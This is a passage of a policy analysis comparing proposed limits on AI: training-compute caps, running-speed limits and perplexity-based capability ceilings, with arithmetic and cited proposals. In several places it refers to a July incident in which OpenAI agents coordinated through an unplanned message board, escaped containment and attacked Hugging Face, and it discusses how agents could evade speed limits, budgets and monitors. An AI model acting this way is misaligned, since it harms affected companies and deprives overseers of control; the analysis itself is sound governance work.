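Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at 50% of peak speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit on an H100. At that rate, 16 chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Newer chips would shorten these times, so a treaty that defined its limits by the number of chips would need to update them. This treaty avoids that problem by expressing its limits in H100-equivalents.

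The treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) outside monitored facilities, because few individuals own that many and reaching the prohibited level of training computation with them would take impractically long. However, 16 H100s could reach the monitoring threshold within weeks.

### The case for a higher cap

A higher cap is easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. A site of that size draws around 10 megawatts and needs large, distinctive cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips looks much more like an ordinary commercial building.

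According to the table, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a month but would take 79 years to break a cap of 10^27. A government that could find only large data centres would therefore have a good chance of enforcing the higher cap but a poor chance of enforcing the lower one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts that this favours a higher cap but gives it little weight, since reliable enforcement would be of little use if the permitted models were themselves catastrophic.

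A higher cap also means giving up less. In the conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead in AI, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Inspections might leak sensitive information, and governments could abuse their new powers over researchers and chips. Hospitals and software companies could keep their existing tools, but they would lose most of the improvements larger models would have brought.

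Many of the runs that a low cap would stop may also pose little danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that oversight should be proportionate to risk, so that it does not needlessly slow low-risk training runs. For example, training a new model with as much computation as gpt-oss-120B would exceed the 10^24 cap fivefold, even though anyone can already download gpt-oss-120B.

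The choice between a cap of 10^24 and a cap of 10^27 depends mainly on how close current models are to being dangerous. If one more generation could produce a system that automates AI research, the higher cap would come too late or only just in time. If such a system is still several generations away, the lower cap would give up most of the benefits of those generations without making people much safer.

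### Reporting thresholds in current law

Existing laws use thresholds on training computation to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU AI Act, for example, places these duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP does.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same number. The figure comes from an executive order by President Biden, since withdrawn, that required developers to report safety test results for models above it. None of these rules bans training above that threshold.

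The treaty's cap is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one, so a developer could break the treaty by training a model too small to trigger the extra duties in any of these laws. If the cap were 10^27, regulators would receive reports on many models before any developer reached it.

Existing regimes rely on developers' own figures for compute, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, none has an independent technical way to check them. This is a bigger problem for a cap than for a reporting threshold. If a company underestimates its compute under a reporting law, regulators may lack information about a model it was allowed to build anyway, but under a cap the same mistake could produce a model the law was meant to prevent.

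### Whether compute is a good proxy for risk

Researchers disagree about whether to use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites Heim and Koessler as supporting them, provided that regulators design them well. Hooker argues against them because compute is a poor proxy for risk. Others would use them only alongside measures that track risk more closely.

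*Beyond Training* (2026) reports one critic's argument that the relationship between compute and risk is "neither stable nor monotonic". The risk that goes with a given amount of compute changes over time, for instance when methods improve, and more compute does not always mean more risk. A small model trained on data about dangerous viruses could do more harm than a much larger one that writes advertisements.

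A training threshold also misses gains made after training through better tools or longer reasoning. *Beyond Training* compares existing regimes and finds that none attaches any obligation to inference. A developer that moved computation from training to inference could stay below the threshold and still offer a more capable system.

Defenders reply that compute only has to serve as a first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly describes thresholds in general as imperfect proxies, but a standard way to decide which companies a rule should cover. Regulators can use a compute threshold to identify, before training starts, which runs deserve an audit, and auditors can then examine the actual risks. The developer of a large but harmless model would face some delay and paperwork.

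This reply is convincing for reporting thresholds but much less so for caps, because a cap has no second stage. A developer can't build a model that would exceed the cap, even if the model would be harmless. Supporters of a cap therefore need the stronger claim that even testing a model above the limit is too dangerous, because the model must be built first.

That claim is plausible for a large jump in capability. It is weaker for gradual training, because a developer can save copies of an unfinished model and let outsiders test them during the run. The treaty already provides for such checks below 10^24 FLOP. A regulator could extend them to larger runs and let training continue only if the latest copy passed. But tests of a half-trained model may miss abilities that appear only after post-training or when someone connects it to tools. The regulator would have to leave a margin for those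 abilities, and nobody yet knows how large it should be.

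## Setting a limit on how fast a model runs

A cap on training computation does not affect models that already exist. Their owners can still run them faster, run more copies at once, or let them work on a problem for longer. Some proposals therefore also limit how much computation a finished system may perform per second.

### Three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that it could take:

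- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation in many fields.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

Suppose a bank wants to find the flaws in its software. A speed superintelligence would do a year of an engineer's work in a day. A collective superintelligence would be like ten thousand engineers who share everything they find. A quality superintelligence might find a flaw that no engineer ever would.

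A limit on running speed directly restricts only speed superintelligence, though it can also restrict collective superintelligence if the law adds up the computation of all the copies that work together. It does little to restrict quality superintelligence. Larger models need more computation for each token, so under a fixed limit a model with ten times as many parameters would run at a tenth of the speed, but it might still think of things that people can't.

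### Holding an AI system to human limits

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes preventing speed superintelligence by limiting an AI system's computing power and memory to what a person has. The system could perform no more operations per second than a human brain, which Bostrom estimates performs at most 10^17.

Under one proposal, more than 10 gigabytes of storage would be considered unsafe, because the system could then keep a copy of Wikipedia and know more than any person. The proposal would also slow the system's decisions, as people take longer to choose when they have more options. Their delay grows with the information in the choice, measured in bits. A choice among eight equally likely options contains three bits and a choice between two contains one, so the system might have to wait three times as long before choosing among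 eight.

The storage limit is too low for today's large models. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Trazzi and Yampolskiy themselves suspected that nobody could build a general AI system under such tight constraints.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2020) also admitted in *Artificial Stupidity* that limiting the hardware would not be enough, repeating that a system held to human speed could "remain qualitatively superintelligent". The brain evolved for particular tasks and may not use the most efficient methods, so a better-designed system could achieve more with the same number of operations. Such a system might also buy extra computing power online.

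Their 2018 paper therefore also proposed restrictions on the software. The system would be unable to rewrite its own code, and its designers would build in some human biases. One was the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long things will take, which the researchers hoped would make the system bad at planning a takeover. Such restrictions are much harder to write into law than a limit on operations per second, and harder to check.

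### Aguirre's definition of running speed

A law that limits running speed has to define which computation counts. The appendixes to Aguirre's Keep the Future Human do this with the "compute causal graph" of a single output, such as an answer or an action. The graph contains every digital computation that could have changed the output if its own result had been different, including those that produced the output, prepared its input and trained the model. If another AI system wrote part of the input, the computation behind that part counts too, and so on back to the point where a person significantly changed the input. If it is unclear whether a computation belongs in the graph, it counts.

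Two further definitions build on this one. *Output compute* is "the total compute in the compute causal graph of a given AI output", including the training compute of every neural network involved. *Inference compute rate* is how quickly output compute changes over a series of outputs:

inference compute rate = compute used to produce the next output ÷ time between the outputs.

For example, suppose a developer trained a model with 10^25 FLOP, and the model then uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP over ten seconds to produce an answer. The output compute is the sum of these, almost all of it from training. The inference compute rate is 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Training doesn't affect the rate, because it adds the same amount to the output compute of every answer.

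For a single model running steadily, the appendixes approximate the rate by the speed of the whole cluster of chips. This works if the cluster is doing one job, but the approximation is far too high if the cluster is serving thousands of unrelated customers, because one customer's conversation doesn't affect another's answer.

### The proposed limits

Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes an initial cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on the compute rate of AI outputs. Developers would have to report models that run above 10^18 FLOP/s. As an incentive to stay well below the cap, anyone operating under a threshold at least ten times lower could avoid strict liability, which requires a company to pay for harm even if nobody proves it was at fault.

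*A Narrow Path*, a plan meant to hold off the danger of extinction from AI for at least 20 years, sets limits ten times lower. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would ban speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s and require a licence from 10^17 FLOP/s.

The table converts these numbers into chips, copies of a model and human brains. It uses the peak speed of an H100 chip, about 10^15 FLOP/s, and an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. Each copy of the model uses 100 billion parameters and produces 100 tokens per second.

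| Running speed | Rule above it | H100 chips | Copies of the model | Human brains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP/s | Licence (Miotti and colleagues) | 100 | 5,000 | 100 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | Reporting (Aguirre) | 1,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | Ban (Miotti and colleagues) | 10,000 | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | Ban (Aguirre) | 100,000 | 5 million | 100,000 |

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose does not limit how fast a model runs. Its threshold of 16 H100s, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, only determines the hardware that inspectors must monitor.

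### How many copies fit under a limit

A model that uses 100 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP, to produce a token. At 100 tokens per second, one copy runs at 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s therefore allows 5 × 10^8 tokens per second, or 5 million copies. If people think at about seven tokens per second, as Aguirre assumes, those copies would produce text as fast as 70 million people thinking around the clock.

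Before and during the attack on Hugging Face, 1,200 agents used the shared message board. By the same arithmetic, that many agents would need only 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, a quarter of the lowest speed in the table. The size of their model isn't public, but even if it were ten times larger than assumed here, they would have stayed far below the limits in both bans.

The estimate leaves out some computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) adds a term for attention, the part of the network that relates each new token to the text before it. The term grows with the length of that text. For a model with 100 layers and an attention width of 10,000, it is about 2 million FLOP for every earlier token. An agent that has read and written 100,000 tokens would need twice the basic estimate for the next one, and an agent that has read and written a million would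 need eleven times the basic estimate. At that length, the 1,200 agents would together run at about 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, enough to require a licence under *A Narrow Path* but a fortieth of the speed at which its ban begins.

The proposed bans would not have stopped a group of agents that had already broken into another company, because the bans target much larger concentrations of computing power.

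### Comparing the limits with the human brain

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) wanted to stop AI near its level at the time, with a running speed around his estimate for humans, 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. His later cap is 10,000 to 100,000 times higher. He warns in the same essay as the later cap that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people, but by his estimate of human speed, the cap would allow systems much faster than that.

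Estimates of how much computation the brain does vary enormously. Joseph Carlsmith studied the question for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and consulted more than 30 experts. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. He saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

The method he trusts most counts signals between brain cells. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times per second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Another method scales up from computer models of the retina and gives 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on the model. Neuroscientists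 can't yet say which details of the brain a computer would have to reproduce.

If 10^15 is right, Aguirre's cap allows as much computation as 100,000 brains. If it takes 10^21, the cap allows a tenth of one.

Even with a precise figure for the brain, a regulator wouldn't know where to set the limit. Carlsmith compares his task to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better engineer might need far fewer. A limit of 10^15 FLOP/s would let the model in the example produce 5,000 tokens per second, about 700 times human speed, because it uses so little computation per token. Holding that model to seven tokens per second would require a limit of 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, while a larger model would need a higher limit to run at the same speed.

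Limiting tokens per second for each copy of a model makes more sense if the aim is to keep AI at a speed people can follow. But developers could get around this limit by designing tokens that stand for whole phrases, or by letting the model do more of its reasoning inside the network before it writes anything. The law would therefore have to define the unit of text and require agents to reason and communicate in language that people can read.

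Clock speed would be an even worse measure. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while a microprocessor ticks about 2 billion times, which makes computers look ten million times faster. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calls such comparisons sloppy and prefers FLOP/s. A single tick does only a tiny part of the computation needed for a thought, and brains do far more in parallel.

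### What counts as one system

A limit on each copy's speed is the simplest to understand. It would restrict work in which each step depends on the result of the last, since extra copies don't help much there. But any number of copies could still divide up other work, so the limit would do little about collective superintelligence.

A limit on each operator would cover all the copies of a model that a company runs, but it would apply equally to a service with millions of separate customers and to a large group of agents working on one project. It could force a company to turn customers away without making any agent safer. A developer could also get around the limit by splitting itself into several companies.

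Inspectors could more easily count the chips in one data centre, and chips with built-in speed limits might make this easier still. But a limit for each cluster has the same problem with unrelated customers, and it would miss agents that work together from different sites.

Aguirre's causal graph avoids much of this, because it counts computation together only where one part could affect another. By this measure, two customers who ask the same model about their holidays are using separate systems. If two agents exchange messages and act on them, each agent's computation counts towards the other's later outputs. The agents behind the July attack would have become one system when they began to use the message board. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, so a limit based on the company's plans would have applied to each one separately.

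The definition has its own weaknesses. To apply it, the operator needs a record of every message, file and tool through which one agent could have influenced another. Such a record is difficult to keep when agents find channels the operator never planned, as they did in July. The chain also ends where a person makes a significant change to the input, so a company could have staff edit the messages passing between two groups of agents and then claim that the groups were separate systems. Regulators would need to decide how much editing counts as a significant change.

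Aguirre's later definition also counts computation done outside the AI model, by any program the model calls, whenever it affects the answer. An agent that runs a large climate simulation could thus appear to be thinking very fast while it was mostly waiting for the result. In his 2023 essay, Aguirre imagined composite systems in which a general model of roughly human speed calls specialised programs with no limit on their speed. People could read the messages between the parts and see why the model had used each program. A separate, lower limit for the general model would fit this design better.

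Limiting the speed of each system also doesn't limit the total speed of all systems combined. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each ran at the speed of an H100, they could support about 200 separate systems at Aguirre's cap.

### Longer reasoning under a rate limit

Running a model for longer can make it more capable. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish sequential methods, in which a model extends or revises one chain of reasoning, from parallel methods, in which it makes many attempts and then chooses among them. Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, played much better when it searched ahead through possible moves than when it relied on its network alone, and it improved further with more search time. Step-by-step reasoning has sometimes given language models new abilities on tasks where increasing model size had stopped improving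 performance.

Parallel attempts are especially useful when it is easy to recognise success. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An agent that finds a working attack in 5% of attempts would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one in 100 attempts if the attempts were independent. Real attempts are not fully independent, since copies of the same model often make the same mistakes. The agent could test each attack and keep one that worked. For tasks where it can't test its answers, it may have to take the most common one, which doesn't help if the model usually gets the question wrong.

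Each further gain in accuracy takes more computation than the last. Earlier experiments had found that accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computation, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive this pattern from theory in their 2025 paper. If ten times as much computation raised a model's score from 50% to 60%, reaching 70% would take another tenfold increase. The pattern can't continue forever, because a score can't exceed 100%. They also report work in which extra computation made answers less accurate.

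A rate limit delays these gains but doesn't prevent any of them, because an agent running at half the speed can do the same total computation in twice the time. A chain of reasoning of 10 million tokens takes 28 hours at 100 tokens per second and about 17 days at seven. The delay would matter in a fast-moving cyberattack but hardly at all in a year-long effort to design a weapon.

To stop longer reasoning from raising capability, a law would have to limit the total computation for each answer or task. Aguirre's training cap already does this in principle, because Keep the Future Human counts all the computation that goes into an output toward the limit of 10^27 FLOP. But a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have nine-tenths of the limit left. Even at the maximum rate of 10^20 FLOP/s, it could work on a single answer for 104 days before reaching the cap.

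A much smaller budget, such as 10^17 FLOP per task, would have more effect. The model in the example could then write about 500,000 tokens by the basic estimate, or about 230,000 with attention included. Regulators would also have to prevent agents from saving their notes and starting again with a fresh budget. Aguirre's definition would count the computation behind those notes, but only if the operator could trace where they came from. A fixed budget would also stop long analyses regardless of their purpose, including medical research as well as crime.

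### Time for oversight and the cost to users

The best argument for a speed limit is that people need time to understand and stop what a system is doing. Aguirre says people can't stay meaningfully involved in a system that runs dramatically faster than they do. Scientific American reported on research that puts conscious human thought at about 10 bits per second. English text contains roughly one bit per letter, so that is two or three tokens per second, a little below Aguirre's figure of seven. People also follow only one train of thought at a time, so an overseer who can keep up with one agent can't keep up with ten.

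A human-speed limit would make a large difference for a single agent. In the 30 minutes that OpenAI's staff have to rule out a false alarm, an agent running at 100 tokens per second writes 180,000 tokens, about as much as a long novel. At seven tokens per second, it writes fewer than 13,000, which one person could read as it writes.

The benefit shrinks when there are many agents. A company with 5,000 agents would need 5,000 people on every shift to follow them all, so in practice it would still rely on automated monitoring and random checks. If an alarm went off, slower agents would give staff more time to react. But in July no monitors were running on the agents' reasoning, so slower agents would mainly have given OpenAI more time to notice in other ways what was happening.

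How much a limit affects users depends on the kind of limit. Few would notice a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on each system, because hardly anyone needs 5 million copies working together. The cap would mainly affect the largest developers, including any that wanted to run a huge automated research programme. Opponents can reply that such a programme might find new medicines, which the cap would delay.

A limit of seven tokens per second on each copy would affect almost everyone. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take 24 minutes instead of less than two. A company could translate a thousand separate documents just as quickly by running more copies, but an engineer tracing one fault through a program would have to wait. The limit could also put defenders at a disadvantage during a cyberattack if the attackers ran their own copies without it.

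A narrower rule would let agents reason quickly but make them wait before certain actions, much like the decision delays that Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed. An agent might analyse a company's accounts at full speed but have to wait an hour before moving money or using a password it had just found. Users would keep most of the benefit of fast AI, and staff would have time to step in before the damage was done. But the rule would work only if the software reliably recognised the dangerous actions and the agent could not get around the delay, so it depends on the same kind of containment that failed in July.

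## Setting a ceiling on measured capability

Limits on training compute and running speed loosen over time, because developers with better methods get more ability out of the same number of operations. A capability ceiling would limit ability directly, so developers could train a model however they liked, on as many chips as they could afford, until it reached the agreed level. Even people who prefer to cap computation often describe their aim in terms of capability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, for example, defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI above a specified capability level.

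A ceiling on capability needs a test, and testing one skill isn't enough for a general-purpose system. If the legal test measured only the ability to find security flaws, a company could limit that skill and let its model improve at everything else. The score has to reflect general ability, including abilities nobody has thought to test. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity.

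### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each token that really came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*),

where *n* is the number of tokens and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities.

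Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, an average of 2 bits per token. The perplexity is 2², or 4. (Natural logarithms give an average of 1.39, and e^1.39 is also about 4.) On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token in the passage a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

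Prediction is closely related to compression. A program can store text in less space by using short codes for the tokens it predicts are likely, and it could store this passage in 8 bits. Pachocki therefore also describes pre-training as building a compressor.

Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, the quantity that pre-training reduces. Lower numbers are better, so a ceiling on capability would be a minimum log-perplexity. The table shows the levels that Pachocki gives in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, converted to perplexity assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

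| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | A later model, not named | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | None yet | Major new abilities of an unknown kind |

The differences look small. The typical probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from about 37% in the top row to about 47% for the 0.76 model.

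### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before anyone exceeds it. His example is a successor to the monitors that read models' chains of thought. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range and to have critics attack each model's safety argument by the time anyone first uses the model. Sam Altman backed the idea of common limits, according to a Reuters report in Hong Kong's *The Standard*.

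Pachocki's urgency comes from what he saw in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and when it moved to the 0.76 model, solutions began to arrive one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in research on pre-training as soon as 2027. AI would then be improving the process that makes AI more intelligent, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would speed up enough to keep up.

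A perplexity limit would catch such improvements whether people or AI systems found them, but a compute cap would miss them. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, whom Mowshowitz quotes, prefers limiting perplexity to limiting compute.

The comparison with mathematics is suggestive at best. A mathematician can check a proof on paper, whereas researchers have to test a new training method in experiments that take chips and time. Pachocki agrees that his field relies more on experiment, but replies that it has often missed simple insights for years. Mowshowitz believes the account of what happened but questions whether lower perplexity caused it, since everything else about the models was improving too.

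Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted. An obvious candidate for the limit would be a score of 0.70, at which he expects the next major abilities to begin appearing. That is 0.06 below the score of the model that made the mathematical discoveries, a smaller step than the 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Turning perplexity into a legal limit

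Pachocki concedes four weaknesses in his measure, and each would cause a different problem for a law.

Companies use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare. OpenAI's figures, for example, come from tests on its own internal code. Companies also use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 bytes equally well, at a total of 1,000 bits. If the first model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the second's cuts it into 200, the first model averages 4 bits per token, a perplexity of 16, and the second averages 5 bits per token, a perplexity of 32. A legal limit of "0.70" would be meaningless unless the law also specified the test text and the unit of measurement.

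This problem looks solvable. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested reporting bits per byte, which would be 1 for both models in the example. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft also ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test text. It scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the scores are comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer. A regulator could keep a secret test text and renew it regularly. Getting every company to take part may be harder. Mowshowitz points out that American securities law might have prevented Anthropic, which had just sold shares to the public, from publishing its scores before December 14.

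The measure isn't tied to any particular task, which suits a general limit but makes the number hard to defend. If a legislator asked why the limit was 0.70 and not 0.72, regulators couldn't point to bombs, cyberattacks or anything else that a voter could picture. OpenAI couldn't tell in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so regulators would have to choose the limit by extrapolating from a few past models and leaving a margin. They also couldn't treat a good score as evidence that a model was reliable, because a low perplexity doesn't prove accuracy, according to Google DeepMind researchers cited by PYMNTS.

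Perplexity's most damaging weakness as a legal limit is that it misses progress made outside pre-training. Reasoning at length makes a model far more capable without changing its perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied how much this matters, using 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured each base model's perplexity on texts written after its training data ended, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and compared the results with the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

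At the same perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models over the same period. About 52% of the progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would therefore have continued if perplexity had not changed. Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov doesn't know whether the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models. A cap would probably lead developers to move staff and chips from pre-training to post-training, which could speed up the remaining half. That half could also slow down, if open-weight developers have been improving their models by training them on the outputs of stronger ones that the cap would hold back. OpenAI's history is less encouraging than the 52%, since perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while its products improved enormously.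 A perplexity limit would therefore need a second limit on the finished system, and Pachocki does mention "perplexity and other measurements".

Finally, nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Some text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a log-perplexity above zero. As models approach that floor, each small improvement corresponds to a larger gain in intelligence. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only a fifth if it is 0.30. A government that lowered its limit by 0.05 at a time might think that it was permitting equal steps when each was larger than the last. Measurement error would also matter more as models neared the floor. OpenAI admits that it has little held-out text to test on, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of its measurement method.

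### Limits relative to people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman call for "evolving limits" on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Because more capable models have been harder to monitor, they think the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability. They favour basing the thresholds on perplexity, which they call their closest approximation of a model's IQ, alongside other evaluations.

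But perplexity, unlike an IQ score, doesn't compare a model with people. A person can't assign probabilities to tens of thousands of possible tokens, and someone who was bad at guessing the next word might still be an excellent engineer. So regulators couldn't tell from a log-perplexity of 0.70 how far a model is above or below human ability. To limit AI relative to people, they would need tests that both can take, such as repairing the same software or planning the same experiment. Those tests stop being useful once the AI system gets everything right, which is roughly where Altman and Brockman's limit is supposed to start to matter.

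They give no value for the first limit. They don't say who would decide whether a developer had reached it or had adequate safeguards, though they accept that interpreting the standards will take some judgment. If each company judged itself, it would be deciding whether to stop its own most valuable project. A panel of rival companies would know the technology, but its members would have commercial reasons to be strict with one another, or to be lenient if they all wanted to continue. A government agency would be more independent, but it would depend heavily on what the companies told it.

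Their essay asks every frontier lab to make a commitment but names no penalty for breaking it, so a company that did would lose only its reputation. They complain that they make costly safety decisions without knowing whether their competitors do the same, and a commitment without a penalty would do little to change that. According to NDTV Profit, Altman himself called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

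Stricter proposals also need a measure of capability. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI. Such a ban would have to distinguish the banned systems from the permitted ones.

### Amodei's conditional thresholds

Dario Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), this is one of five principles for legislation that he published on the same day as Altman and Brockman's essay. The other four are mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies and a waiting period.

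Amodei's preference for thresholds fits his argument that the size of the risk depends on the choices people make: how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, two models of equal ability can differ greatly in risk, and the law should treat them differently. A compute cap would stop both models, while a conditional threshold would stop only the one without good safeguards. The public would still get the benefits of the other, which matters to Amodei because he regards a general halt as undesirable.

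It would also reward the company that invested in safety. Under Pachocki's version, a single milestone in monitoring could let every company proceed, including those that had done nothing to reach it, unless each also had to show that it was using the new method.

Lifland and his colleagues disagree with Amodei on this point and would rather cap the computation that companies spend on AI research. They think people will inevitably dispute whether a model is too risky, because the science of risk assessment is still immature. They nevertheless want the government to have the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own gains.

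This disagreement is mostly about what an agency can do reliably today. Inspectors can count chips and hours with moderate accuracy. But experts can only offer opinions on whether a company's security is good enough for a model that can plan cyberattacks, and the company will have hired most of those experts. However, compute becomes a worse guide to capability every year, and counting it accurately does little good if it doesn't track capability. Amodei's approach would be more convincing if Anthropic had named a measure. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic says it prefers capability evaluations to perplexity but has not offered a specific alternative.

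### A composite score or a list of dangers

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ivanov used, is one possible alternative. Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number, so it can compare models that did not all take the same tests. The index measures finished models, including gains from post-training and from reasoning at length. Epoch estimates that the frontier has been rising by 16.6 points a year. At that rate, a ceiling ten points above the best current model would take effect after about seven months.

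Ivanov's results suggest that the index and perplexity measure much the same thing, apart from the progress that perplexity misses. A simple formula using only a model's perplexity and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the index. The results changed little whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's choice of code distorted its figures. But his sample of 19 models is small, and their developers had no legal reason to alter their scores.

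The index would be hard to use as a legal limit because its tests have to keep changing. Tests that separated GPT-2 from GPT-3 were largely useless by GPT-4, which got nearly everything right. Epoch therefore has to keep adding harder tests, and each addition could move a model across the legal limit even if the model hadn't changed. A law could freeze the list of tests, but they would then gradually stop distinguishing between the most capable systems. Whoever chose the tests would also decide which abilities count. A company whose models were strong in mathematics would want fewer mathematical problems in the index to keep its scores under the limit, whereas today it wants more of them to raise its scores.

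The safety frameworks that AI companies publish instead set thresholds for particular dangers, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. These thresholds are easier to justify than a general score because each corresponds to a harm that people can understand and suggests a remedy. A general score of 150 doesn't show which safeguards a model needs, but the ability to help make a pathogen calls for filters on biological questions and strong protection against theft of the model's weights.

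But a list of dangers covers only the ones its writers thought of. OpenAI's 0.76 model would not have crossed any threshold for its mathematics, because proving theorems isn't dangerous. Yet the sudden jump in mathematics convinced Pachocki that a similar one could happen in AI research. He expects the next abilities to surprise people too, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

It makes sense to use a general measure together with tests for particular dangers. The general measure could determine when a developer has to stop and let outsiders examine a model, and the tests could determine which safeguards the model needs before the developer continues. The general measure would then serve as a first filter, like a compute threshold, and an error of a few points would matter less than under a fixed ceiling.

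### Whether anyone can measure what a model can do

Developers learn what a model can do only after training it, which was the reason for capping compute instead. A limit on perplexity partly avoids this problem because perplexity falls gradually during training, so engineers can monitor it and stop the run before it reaches the limit. They can also use scaling laws to forecast its final value roughly. Skill tests give much less warning because a partly trained model doesn't yet show all the skills it will have.

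Even afterwards, the result depends on how the testers use the model. Choosing the prompts, tools and training that bring out its full ability is known as elicitation, and nobody knows the best method in advance. Pachocki says GPT-4 was already good at step-by-step reasoning, which led OpenAI to develop this ability and eventually build its reasoning models. An agency that tested GPT-4 on its release in 2023, correctly applying the methods of the time, would still have greatly underestimated what developers could later do with a base model of that quality.

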